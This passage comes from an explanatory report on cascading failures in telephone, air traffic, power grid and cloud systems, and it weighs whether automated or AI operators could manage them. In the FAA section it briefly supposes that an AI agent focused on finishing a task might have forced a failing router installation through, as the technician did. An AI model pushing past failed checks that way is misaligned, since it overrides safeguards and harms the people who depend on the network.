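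AT&T said it had tested the software rigorously and could not have predicted the combination of events. Laboratory tests could plausibly have missed the fault, since the code had run on the live network for a month, including the Christmas season, before it failed. But someone reading the program could have found the misplaced instruction, and Burke argues that a stricter programming language would have made it much more obvious.

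### Nine hours to stop the cycle

The disruption lasted until 11:30 p.m. Sims (1990), in *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption*, reported that customers dialled 148 million calls that day and the network completed 83 million, leaving 65 million uncompleted. Burke puts the figure at more than 50 million, and Sterling, in *Crashing the System*, puts it at about 70 million. All three figures probably overstate the number of conversations lost, because people redialled. A Hilton spokeswoman said it might take her ten calls to get through (Sims, 1990, *Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance*).

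AT&T's engineers first tried their standard procedures, which had always been more than adequate. When these failed, they knew the problem was new to them. Specialists from Bell Labs, the company's research arm, joined them from three states and helped them try to work out the cause from signalling messages and patterns of errors. They stabilised the network by suspending signalling traffic on its backup links, which reduced the number of messages reaching the affected processors. The faulty update was meant to give switches faster access to those links. Engineers removed it on Tuesday, then found the flaw and reproduced it in a laboratory.

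A simplified calculation suggests why fewer messages helped so much. Suppose call attempts reach a neighbour at random, at an average rate of *λ* per second, and each processor is vulnerable for *T* seconds. The expected number of pairs less than a hundredth of a second apart is about

0.01 × λ² × T.

With four seconds of vulnerability, the expected number of dangerous pairs is 0.16 at two messages a second and 0.04 at one, so halving the traffic cuts it to a quarter. A switch dropped out only if both its processors failed, so if the two failures are independent, the chance of losing it falls to roughly a sixteenth. With 113 neighbours, each failing switch would disable two or three others at the higher rate, and the failure would keep spreading. At the lower rate, it would disable about 0.2 on average, and the failure would die out. These rates are invented but plausible, since Burke says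 a switch could handle up to 700,000 calls an hour, or about 1.7 a second for each neighbour.

So the engineers could stop the cycle before they understood it. On Singapore's Circle Line, the braking continued until investigators had identified the train responsible. A fixed rule might have stopped the 1990 cycle automatically, for example by making every restarted switch resume traffic slowly, whatever had caused the restart. In Ashby's terms, such a rule has a high *k*, because one reply deals with many disturbances. But no built-in rule was strong enough, so the engineers had to improvise one.

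A second supplier limits the damage from an outage only if customers can switch to it. AT&T's rivals, MCI and US Sprint, also used the new switching technology and reported no problems. The Pacific Stock Exchange had designed its trading network to switch to another carrier if one failed, and had little trouble. Most customers were less prepared. They could have reached a rival network by dialling an access code, but AT&T's operators at first refused to tell them this because company policy forbade it.

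### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

The AT&T failure did not affect air traffic control, because its communications ran separately by microwave. In 2026, the failure was in air traffic control's own network, which the defence contractor L3Harris owns and runs. The network links radar and radio sites to control centres, including the 22 en route centres that direct aircraft at high altitude. L3Harris was replacing copper lines with fibre and installing new devices from Juniper Networks. The devices were to replace Cisco routers made in 2001, which the FAA said were due for replacement in 2006, according to The Korea Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* (2026).

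The timeline below combines three sources. MeriTalk reported the FAA's account, and IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt* gives the times of the order. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* covers later testimony by the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford.

| Eastern Time | Event |
|---|---|
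| 21 October | An L3Harris technician tries to install a new router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and fails |
| About three weeks before the failure | L3Harris replaces a router at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas |
| 13 November | The technician returns to El Dorado and completes the installation with difficulty |
| About 3:30 p.m. | Radar and radio feeds become unstable, eventually at 17 of the 22 en route centres |
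| 3:54 p.m. | The FAA orders a nationwide ground stop |
| 8:15 p.m. | Departures resume |

Bedford said the technician did not know that the main fibre line had a fault, which kept the router from configuring itself properly. The technician "ultimately forced it through", and the new configuration sent a flood of signals over a backup copper line and across the network. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that equipment in Amarillo also began flooding the network when the El Dorado router came on. The FAA counted about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which is only 200 to 250 a second but was enough to destabilise the older equipment. According to WSOC-TV's *FAA leader to face Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide*, controllers reported intermittent signals on both primary and backup lines. The backups therefore did not provide an independent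 way round the fault.

L3Harris stabilised the network by blocking El Dorado and Amarillo. Technicians also switched off a broadcasting function on the two routers and, as a precaution, on about 60 similar ones. The ground stop came amid a wave of unrelated computer outages, and finding its source took hours. An FAA employee helped locate it, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. In 2009, a router upgrade by L3Harris's predecessor also disrupted air traffic, and an FAA report found that the system meant to alert engineers to overloaded routers had failed.

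The counts of cancelled flights differ because they cover different flights and periods. The FAA reported about 12,462 cancellations for 13 November, 9,082 of them by major airlines. The tracking service FlightAware counted 9,132 cancellations and about 7,030 delays, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* gives a total of more than 18,000 cancellations over three days. The FAA cautioned that not all of the cancellations on the 13th resulted directly from the ground stop, so its figure is an upper limit on the cancellations the stop directly caused that day.

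### The dispute over the cause

L3Harris (2026) published its own explanation on 30 November, the evening before Bedford testified. The company blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent change from copper to fibre had made worse, and said it had asked the router's manufacturer for a software change.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns Juniper, replied that its device had performed "exactly as it was configured" and that the request did not concern any router it made, according to *L3Harris Technologies* (Burke, 2026). *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (The Straits Times) reported that HPE's chief executive described the device as a platform for connecting older circuits to modern packet networks, not a router. The Wall Street Journal's sources said L3Harris had sent its request to Cisco.

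In its analysis, Cisco blames L3Harris for putting Juniper devices with the broadcasting feature switched on at the edge of the network, when they are better suited to the centre. Cisco also says L3Harris was slow to detect the instability, which prolonged the disruption. Cisco is not neutral, since the flood overwhelmed its routers.

These accounts conflict less than the companies' statements suggest. A device can follow its settings exactly even if they are wrong for its location, and older routers can be unable to handle the result. The main disagreement is over who should have prevented this. Duffy told the Senate on 2 December that "this was our vendor's error" and that the router was sound, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. But he also admitted that the FAA should have supervised L3Harris better, and Bedford said the failure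 had exposed a design flaw that the agency had taken steps to address.

The root cause was still unsettled in early December. Bedford's findings were preliminary, and he said the FAA had been unable to interview the technician. Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate and accused L3Harris of withholding network logs. L3Harris says it gave the FAA full access. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, points out that the company's statement does not mention El Dorado or Amarillo or explain why the flood reached control centres across the country. Bedford's account of the faulty fibre line in Arkansas also does not explain why a router in Texas that had been in place for three weeks contributed to the flood.

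### What a good installation record could hide

Officials said technicians had installed the same devices at least 68 times before without problems. If each installation had a 1% chance of causing such a failure, a run of 68 without one would still happen about half the time. L3Harris planned to install 3,648 of the devices, according to NBC Palm Springs' *FAA Pauses New Juniper Router Installations After Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), so a 1% rate would mean about 36 failures over the full programme. The true rate is unknown, and 68 successes are too few to show that it is low enough.

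Only 69 of the new devices were in operation, less than 2% of the total. This resembles a staged rollout, in which engineers send a change to a few machines first and to the rest only if nothing breaks. It limits how many machines carry a flaw, which might have helped AT&T, where every switch had the faulty code. But a few machines can still send messages across the whole network. In 2026, two sites disrupted most of the country because the old routers all shared a weakness and nothing stopped the flood from reaching them.

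### What would have replaced the people

Jalopnik's *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that AI played no part in the failure, although early speculation blamed the FAA's new AI tools. No autonomous controller caused the failure, so it is not evidence that software operators are dangerous. If Bedford's account is right, the immediate cause was a technician who continued a job that was going badly. A program with a fixed rule to abandon any installation that failed its checks would have stopped. An AI agent that prioritized finishing the task might have continued, as the technician did.

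People also contained the failure, and some of what they did looks easy to automate. A rule could halt departures whenever several control centres have unstable feeds at once. A false alarm would be expensive but safe, like an unnecessary stop on a metro. Another rule could disconnect any site that sends far more connection attempts than normal, even if nobody knew the cause. That would probably have ended the flood in minutes, but it could also remove equipment that controllers use, such as the radio site at El Dorado or the radar site at Amarillo. If a shared flaw made hundreds of sites exceed the limit together, the rule would disconnect them all. Designers would need to cap how many sites it could disconnect and decide what should happen once it reached the cap.

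Aircraft already in the air were the harder problem because, unlike trains, they could not stop and wait. Nearly 3,500 were flying when the FAA issued the order. Controllers and pilots landed all of them safely using some radio frequencies and radar feeds that still worked. This is good evidence that people can work with a damaged network, but little evidence of how they would have managed with no network at all.

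Without controllers, software would have had to determine which feeds were reliable, keep aircraft apart and put them in order for landing. Rules written in advance could cover much of this, but gaps in radar coverage might coincide with storms, low fuel or a closed runway in combinations nobody had planned for. The argument's third step looks sound for those cases, because something would have to improvise.

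Where that software ran would matter as much as how well it planned. A central program that reached radios and radars through L3Harris's network would have lost contact with aircraft when the network failed. Copies at each control centre could have used whatever feeds still reached them, but might have struggled to coordinate with one another. Software on board the aircraft would depend least on the ground. Airliners already carry equipment that detects nearby aircraft directly and tells the pilots to climb or descend, but it is meant to prevent imminent collisions and cannot organise thousands of landings. Removing the pilots as well would take away the people who could still fly the aircraft and look out of the window when the ground network failed.

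## Electricity grids and the blackouts of 2003 and 2025

Operators can't pause a power grid while they work out what is wrong, and a disturbance can cross a continent in seconds. Engineers therefore leave the fastest decisions to automatic equipment and build in enough spare capacity to give people time for the slower ones. This arrangement failed in Ohio in 2003, when operators had about an hour to act but didn't know that their lines were failing. It failed differently in Spain in 2025, when the decisive events took less than 90 seconds.

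### Which decisions are automatic

| Time scale | Typical actions | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions of a second | Disconnecting a line with a short circuit, or a generator outside its voltage limits | Relays with preset limits |
| Seconds to minutes | Adjusting power stations as frequency drifts, cutting off customers if it falls too far | Automatic controllers, with people watching |
| Minutes to hours | Choosing which power stations run, switching lines, relieving overloads | People, with help from forecasting and simulation software |
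| Hours to days | Restarting power stations and reconnecting customers after a blackout | People in control rooms and on site |

A relay measures current and voltage and opens a circuit breaker when they pass a set limit. During a fault in Virginia in 2024, relays cleared each short circuit in 42 to 66 milliseconds, according to the *Incident Review* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's grids.

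Frequency is the number of cycles the current completes each second. It rises when power stations supply more power than is being used and falls when they supply less. Generators correct small changes themselves, and a program called automatic generation control adjusts selected power stations to match demand and agreed exchanges with neighbouring grids.

Slower decisions depend on the N-1 rule, which requires that the grid always be able to survive the loss of any single element, such as a large power station or line. After such a loss, operators have 30 minutes to prepare the grid for the next one. The rule gives the grid something like a temporary safe state, in which it can carry on as it is while people plan. This protection fails if the next loss comes before operators have prepared for it, or if nobody knows about the first.

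### The North American blackout of 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout affected an area with about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) put the lost demand at 61,800 megawatts and the cost to the United States at between $4 billion and $10 billion. Some parts of the country had no power for four days, and Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

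The 2003 blackout began in northern Ohio, in the part of the grid that the utility FirstEnergy controlled. Just before the first important line failed there, the system met the N-1 rule and could have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures.

| Eastern Daylight Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm program stops working, and its operators don't notice |
| 14:41 | The server running the program fails, and a backup takes over |
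| 14:54 | The backup fails too |
| 15:05 | The Harding-Chamberlin line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
| 15:32 | The Hanna-Juniper line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:41 | The Star-South Canton line touches a tree and disconnects for good |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that something is seriously wrong |
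| 16:05 | The Sammis-Star line disconnects |
| 16:10–16:12 | The grid breaks apart across the north-east |

Heavy current heats a power line, and the hot metal expands and sags. When a sagging line touches a tree and disconnects, its current moves to other lines, which heat up and sag further. In 2003, the Hanna-Juniper line was carrying 88% of its emergency rating when it failed, and the Star-South Canton line was carrying 93%. Both lines could probably have carried those loads if the trees had been properly cut back.

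When the three lines failed, their power shifted to a network of smaller lines, which began to collapse. That overloaded Sammis-Star, the last large line into Cleveland from the south. After it disconnected, automatic equipment caused most of the further outages. Relays disconnected individual lines and generators to protect them, which left the remaining equipment with more to carry. Within nine seconds, starting at 16:10:36, lines and power stations disconnected in Michigan, Ohio separated from Pennsylvania, and the north-east separated from the rest of the eastern grid.

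### What the software failure caused

The alarm program stalled while processing one event, and new data piled up behind it until its memory buffers overflowed. GE, which supplied the software, later traced the stall to a race condition that let two processes write to the same data at once. As at AT&T in 1990, the backup offered little protection, because the system moved the alarm program to the second server in its stalled state, and that server failed 13 minutes later.

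The rest of the control system kept collecting accurate measurements for most of the afternoon and sending them to neighbouring grids. But FirstEnergy's operators relied on alarms to identify which of thousands of readings mattered, and they assumed that all was well when none sounded. They had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system. The two servers automatically paged the computer staff, who restarted the main server without telling the control room or checking with it that the alarms worked again.

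Several people outside the control room noticed the problem. American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility, called at 14:32 to ask about a brief trip on a shared line, and again at 15:19 to confirm it. FirstEnergy's operator replied both times that he saw no problem. The Perry nuclear plant reported voltage spikes on its equipment. By then the operators suspected a fault but thought it was on somebody else's system. They also lacked a wall map of the network, which many control rooms had and which might have shown them the lost lines.

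Better coordination could have made up for the missing alarms. MISO, the regional organisation overseeing FirstEnergy's grid, was using a model with out-of-date information about one line. It received a signal when Harding-Chamberlin disconnected, but its software showed only that some circuit breakers had changed position. PJM, which coordinated a neighbouring region, and AEP saw an overload coming and began arranging to reduce power transfers by 350 MW. Later analysis found that this would hardly have helped, because most of the power on the overloaded line was going to local customers.

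Cutting off some of those customers could have contained the failure. The task force modelled disconnecting 500 to 1,000 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about 7% to 15% of what the area was using, before 15:41. This might not have kept the Star-South Canton line in service, because a tree was already touching it, but based on the modelling, Sammis-Star would probably have stayed in service. The wider cascade followed the loss of Sammis-Star, so a deliberate local blackout could probably have prevented it.

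With working alarms, operators would have learned of the first line loss at 15:05. Under the N-1 rule, they would have had until 15:35 to respond, but the second line failed at 15:32, so they might have followed the rule and still lost two lines. They would then have had nine minutes before the third failure and 24 more before Sammis-Star failed. However, the task force also found that FirstEnergy had not trained its operators adequately for emergencies and had no effective programme for cutting off customers by hand, so they might not have used that time to act.

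NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) goes further and rejects the alarm failure as a cause, attributing the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations. This makes sense for assigning responsibility, but it understates the software's part, because the fault took away the operators' main source of warning throughout the hour in which they could have acted. The fault therefore helps to explain why the line failures caused by trees, which began as a local problem, went unanswered for so long.

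A fixed rule for disconnecting customers could have helped even if no one had diagnosed the problem. Some North American utilities had relays that disconnected customers automatically when voltage fell too low, but FirstEnergy had no adequate scheme of this kind around Cleveland. Such relays take their own measurements, so they would have worked without the control room's computers. A software operator might have done better than the human operators if it had read the raw measurements, but it would have missed the same failures if it had waited for the alarm program to alert it.

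### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts, which published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls the event the most severe blackout in Europe for more than 20 years and the first of its kind.

The central problem was high voltage. Grid operators control voltage with reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded lines supply it, so voltage tends to rise when less power flows. Operators can bring the voltage down by connecting large coils called shunt reactors.

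The timeline combines a briefing by the panel, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), with a detailed article on the full report, Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Central European Summer Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power and voltage swing back and forth in two episodes. Operators reduce exports and reconnect lines, which calms the swings but raises voltage |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise at many points as solar and wind output falls |
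| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW begins to disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

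Most of Spain's wind and solar plants kept reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of the voltage. A plant generating 100 MW might absorb 20 units of reactive power. If its output drops to 60 MW, it absorbs only 12 units, and voltage rises. If the voltage then passes the plant's safety limit and the plant disconnects, it stops absorbing those 12 units too, which raises the voltage at other plants. As with AT&T's switches, the failure grows when each disconnection causes more than one other.

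Spain's voltage rules also left little room for error. They allowed the 400-kilovolt (kV) network to reach 435 kV, but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The gap between the two limits was therefore at most 5 kV. With the 420 kV limit used elsewhere in Europe, it would have been 15 to 20 kV. Some plants had protection settings below the required limits, and some disconnected instantly instead of staying connected through a brief spike.

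Reactors could have absorbed more reactive power, but staff had to switch them by hand. Operators had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when voltage was low during the swings. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected, and operators had no time to connect the rest. The panel's simulations suggest that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

Automatic defences worked as designed but didn't help. They were meant for a shortage of generation, so they disconnected customers when frequency fell. Disconnecting customers also reduces the flow on power lines, which tends to raise voltage. Heavy spinning generators provide inertia, which resists sudden changes in frequency. More inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of the European grid either, according to passages of the report quoted in *Reflections From the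 Iberian Blackout* (2026) by UKERC, a British energy research centre.

Even the official method of classifying incidents was suited to slower events. Voltage in Spain stayed more than 10% above its nominal value for 16 seconds, according to a section of the report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026). The European method counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, so it counted no such violations in Spain before the blackout.

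Before the panel reported, the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), argued that its own reactors had worked correctly and that certain generators had failed to control voltage as the regulations required. The panel did find that several large conventional power stations had provided less voltage control than they should have, but it also found that manual switching of reactors was too slow. That is consistent with Red Eléctrica's claim about its reactors, since a reactor can work correctly and still not help if nobody connects it in time. UKERC adds that Red Eléctrica had already asked for rules requiring renewable plants to control voltage and was waiting for the regulator's approval.

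Equipment following its settings could have produced the whole cascade without a software fault, although the panel can't rule out faults at individual plants. According to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*, the panel couldn't find out why some generating units disconnected because fault records were missing.

Simple devices with badly matched settings blacked out two countries, which weakens the view that a planning program is the main source of danger. The case also gives little support to the idea that a grid needs such a program to survive a fast failure. The panel recommends that reactors switch automatically and that generators respond directly to voltage, and fixed rules can do both. Planning might have helped in the ten minutes before the collapse, after the operators had calmed the swings. A program that simulated the side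 effects of their actions could have warned them that voltage had become harder to control. But voltage on the main network had settled below 420 kV by then, so the program would have had to treat an apparently normal grid as fragile.

### Data centres that disconnect together

Customers' equipment can cause the same problem as generators. On 10 July 2024, data centres in Virginia drawing about 1,500 MW switched to backup power after a fault on one transmission line. NERC found that the data centres' own protection systems had disconnected all of them from the grid, and that the utility's equipment had disconnected none.

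Most of the loss came from two automatic schemes that interfered with each other. Power lines are often set to reconnect after a fault, since many faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, and three attempts to reconnect from each end of the line caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Many data centres had equipment that counted dips and typically switched to backup power after three in a minute. The first three came within 16 seconds. About 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at the third dip and did not return for hours, because staff had to reconnect the buildings by hand.

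Frequency and voltage rose only slightly, and operators brought voltage down by disconnecting capacitors, which supply reactive power. A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. PJM, whose territory now includes Virginia, reported that 2,970 MW of data centres disconnected after a line fault. The loss of demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. By PJM's count, total demand fell by about 3,800 MW, or just under 4%. Operators reduced generation and restored the balance within nine minutes.

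The second wave was a small cascade like the one in Iberia, in which high voltage makes equipment disconnect and each disconnection raises the voltage further. In Virginia, the equipment that disconnected was using power rather than generating it, so frequency rose instead of falling. The rest of PJM's grid was large enough to absorb the lost demand.

In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services writing in a personal capacity, blames designs that companies reused from one campus to the next. As a result, thousands of devices with nearly identical settings respond to the same dip together. This is the fifth step of the argument, a shared flaw in many copies, though no planning software is involved. Each data centre avoids an outage by leaving the grid early, and its owner sees a backup system that worked. But the largest loss that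 grid operators have to prepare for more than doubled in two years. US regulators have ordered NERC to write binding standards for these customers, and Savalia wants data centres to coordinate their settings with utilities before the standards arrive.

### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need outside electricity to run their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. To restart a dead grid, operators carry out a black start. They begin with stations that can start on their own, such as some hydroelectric plants, and use them to power nearby lines and other stations. This creates small electrical islands, which operators enlarge and then join together. At each step, they must connect enough demand to keep the generators stable but not so much that frequency collapses. They can also bring in power from a neighbouring grid that is still running.

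Spain and Portugal used both methods. By 3:30 p.m., Spain had eight islands running, according to Power Peak Digest, and lines from France and Morocco were supplying power. But black starts failed in several regions, including Galicia, Cantabria and Andalusia, and operators had to restore those regions from neighbouring ones. Portugal finished restoring its transmission grid at 12:22 a.m. and Spain at about 4 a.m. By 7 a.m., 99.95% of Spanish demand was back, according to Red Eléctrica (2025).

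Power Magazine lists several reasons for the delays. Some black-start units were hard to start. Telephone systems failed at power stations and local distribution companies, though the national grid operators' own systems kept working. Solar panels that operators could not monitor or control came back on and upset the balance between supply and demand in small electrical islands. The panel recommends realistic black-start tests every three years, and voice and data links that work for at least 24 hours without public networks.

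Recovery took more than 500 times as long as the collapse. For much of that time people were working around equipment that had not behaved as planned, which supports the argument's second step, though less strongly than the Circle Line case does. Restoring a region from its neighbours is a standard alternative to a black start, so operators were choosing among known methods under pressure, not inventing a new one. A program could store the same methods, but it would still need to notice when an island was becoming unstable, decide which measurements to trust and change the order of work. It would also need communications and backup power that outlasted the blackout, and people on site to deal with machines that failed to start.

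### What AI has done on grids

Researchers have tested AI mostly on decisions that take minutes to hours, the third row of the table. In 2019, RTE, the French transmission operator, began a series of competitions called *Learning to Run a Power Network*. Programs controlled a simulated grid, usually in steps of five minutes, and tried to prevent overloads by changing how lines connected at substations or by adjusting power stations. Many entrants used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a higher score. A team from the Chinese company Baidu won a 2020 contest in which an automated opponent disconnected lines during the run. A 2021 contest rewarded programs that warned a human operator before getting into trouble, but not so often that the operator would stop paying attention.

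These contests showed that programs can find useful switching actions that people might overlook among thousands of possibilities. They provide much less evidence about preventing a blackout like Spain's. That collapse took 84 seconds, from the first rapid rise in voltage to the loss of the last link, and would fit inside a single five-minute step of the simulator. The simulator also calculated a settled state at each step and left out the rapid changes in voltage between steps.

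Researchers have since been cautious about moving from simulators to real grids. RL2Grid, a 2025 benchmark that Enrico Marchesini and colleagues built on RTE's simulator, tested standard reinforcement-learning methods and concluded that real systems would need new ones. In control rooms, operators have mainly used AI for supporting tasks such as forecasting demand and solar output. In 2025, California's grid operator announced a trial of generative AI to help process equipment outage reports, which its engineers had been processing by hand. A mistake could mislead an operator, but the program would not open circuit breakers. Legal limits on AI in critical infrastructure also discourage operators from going further.

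There appears to be no public case of an AI system restarting a dead transmission grid, either in an emergency or in a full-scale drill. Researchers have trained programs to plan restoration in simulations, mostly of local networks. The RTE competitions did not test restoration, because a run ended when the simulated grid collapsed.

The black-start tests that the Iberian panel wants every three years would be a sensible place to begin testing automated restoration. A program could propose each step while people kept control of the switches, and engineers could compare its plan with what the operators did. Real blackouts will supply little evidence. UKERC quotes an estimate of only one or two major outages a year worldwide, each on a different grid. Most testing would therefore have to take place in simulators, which would need to include telephone failures, generators that fail to start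 and solar panels that reconnect without warning.

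## Cloud services and automatic updates: the failures of AWS and CrowdStrike

Cloud computing is probably the most automated large infrastructure. Power grid operators still switch many devices by hand, but software in a data centre decides which machine runs each customer's program. When a machine fails, the software moves the work to another, spreads traffic over the remaining machines, and updates the addresses that other programs use to reach them. People write this software, replace broken hardware, and take over when the automation fails.

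No human staff could do the routine work of running a large cloud service. Amazon, Google and Microsoft operate millions of servers, according to The Week's *Blackouts*. If a company had a million servers and 5% of them failed each year, it would have to move work off about 137 machines a day. Managing addresses is an even larger job. The domain name system (DNS) translates names, such as those of websites, into the numerical addresses of machines. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), has database services that each need hundreds of thousands of DNS records in a single region. At one minute per record, a person would need more than 3,300 hours to go through 200,000 of them once.

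### How AWS lost the address of its own database

Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific Time, a fault in this address automation started a 14.5-hour disruption at AWS's data centres in northern Virginia. The disruption affected services including Snapchat, Fortnite and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to Fox Business' *AWS-type outages 'won't be the last,' and industry faces systemic risks*. AWS gives its own account in *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025).

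DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services use. A program called the Planner regularly drew up a new plan of which load balancers (devices that share traffic among servers) DynamoDB's addresses should point to. Programs called Enactors then wrote the plan into the DNS records. AWS ran three Enactors independently in separate groups of data centres, so that updates would continue if one failed. The failure happened like this:

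1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, and started updating addresses. It then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans. Another Enactor took one of these and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. The faster Enactor started a clean-up that deletes very old plans.
4. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had made its check too long ago to notice the problem.
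5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use. DynamoDB's main address became an empty record.

This was a race condition, like the faults at AT&T in 1990 and FirstEnergy in 2003. The empty record also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so the automation could not repair the error. A stricter rule would have prevented the failure, such as requiring the Enactor to repeat its check at the moment of writing or barring the clean-up from deleting a plan in use.

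Engineers took 50 minutes to trace the problem to DNS. By 1:15 a.m. temporary fixes had brought back internal tools they needed for the rest of the repair, and by 2:25 a.m. they had restored all the records.

### Overload that outlasts its trigger

Engineers restored the missing address after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption continued for almost 12 more hours. Several services that depended on DynamoDB could not recover by themselves.

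| Part of AWS | Why it stayed broken | What engineers did | Recovered (Pacific Time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager of physical servers | Its requests expired before it could finish them | Limited new work and restarted some of the manager's machines | 5:28 a.m. |
| Manager of network settings | It had a backlog of settings to send to new virtual machines | Reduced its load | 10:36 a.m. |
| Load balancers | Health checks failed on new machines without network settings, and automation removed working capacity | Switched off the automatic removal | 2:09 p.m. |
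| Redshift, a data-analysis service | Automation tried to replace machines when no new ones could start | Stopped the backlog growing and restored the remaining clusters | 4:05 a.m. the next day |

The server manager is the clearest example. It holds a lease on each physical server and renews it every few minutes by checking the server's state. The checks needed DynamoDB, so leases began to expire when DynamoDB's address disappeared. Virtual machines already running kept running, but AWS could not start new ones on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. This led to what AWS calls "congestive collapse", in which the attempts took so long that they timed out before finishing, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue.

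An invented example shows how this can continue indefinitely. Suppose the manager can set up 1,000 new leases a minute, each request expires after five minutes, and renewing an existing lease takes almost no work. If 20,000 requests arrive together, the first 5,000 succeed. By then the other 15,000 have expired, and 15,000 replacements have joined the queue behind them. If the manager can't detect that a request has expired until it has done the work, it spends the next 15 minutes on expired requests. By the time it reaches the replacements, they have expired too, so it keeps working at full speed without setting up any usable new leases, even though the original fault is gone.

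If engineers empty the queue and admit 4,000 requests at a time, the same manager finishes the remaining 15,000 in about 15 minutes. AWS's engineers did something similar at 4:14 a.m., when they limited incoming work and restarted machines to clear the queues. They had no established procedure for this and had already tried several other measures.

This supports the second step of the argument, that recovering from unforeseen failures takes improvisation. But AWS's planned changes are mostly fixed rules, such as limiting new work according to queue length and capping how much capacity one load balancer can remove. Like a slow restart for AT&T's switches, these rules don't depend on knowing what caused the overload. AWS also switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could correct them.

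Designers had planned for some failures, but not for the forms those failures took. AWS's support website moved to another region as intended. It could bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. But the system responded with invalid data, and the website locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

An AI agent in charge of recovery would have needed tools that worked without DynamoDB. If it ran in the same region, it might also have been unable to start new copies of itself when the work increased. The engineers needed such tools too, but they could reason about the problem without a working data centre.

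### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

AWS engineers could repair their company's failure remotely because they could still reach the machines. The security company CrowdStrike caused a failure that stopped the machines themselves from working. CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for signs of attack, and the company regularly sends it small files of detection rules so that it can recognise new kinds of attack without a new version of the program.

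CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a new type of rule that had 21 fields, although the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch did no harm while the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, because the program never read a value for that field. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule with a specific condition in the 21st field. The program tried to read a 21st value, beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

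CrowdStrike had several chances to notice the mismatch. Its build tools didn't compare the number of fields with the number of values. All 12 automated test cases used a wildcard in the 21st field, and so did the first rules it sent to customers, so several successful updates gave false reassurance. A separate program, the Content Validator, checked the new rules but was built on the assumption that the software would supply 21 values. None of these checks could detect the mismatch, and more tests with wildcards would not have helped.

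The update crashed more than 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). Quartz's *'Today was not a security or cyber incident', CrowdStrike CEO says* reported effects on airlines, banks, hospitals and the London Stock Exchange, and cited CrowdStrike's claim that more than half of the Fortune 500 used its software. The spread of one faulty update to so many machines is the copying described in the argument's fifth step, though the faulty rules contained no AI. CrowdStrike describes them as configuration data, separate from the AI models in its software.

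Falcon loads early when Windows starts, to catch malicious programs that also start early. An affected machine therefore crashed again each time it restarted, often before it could receive a correction over the network. In most cases someone had to start the machine in a special mode that did not load Falcon, delete the faulty file, and restart.

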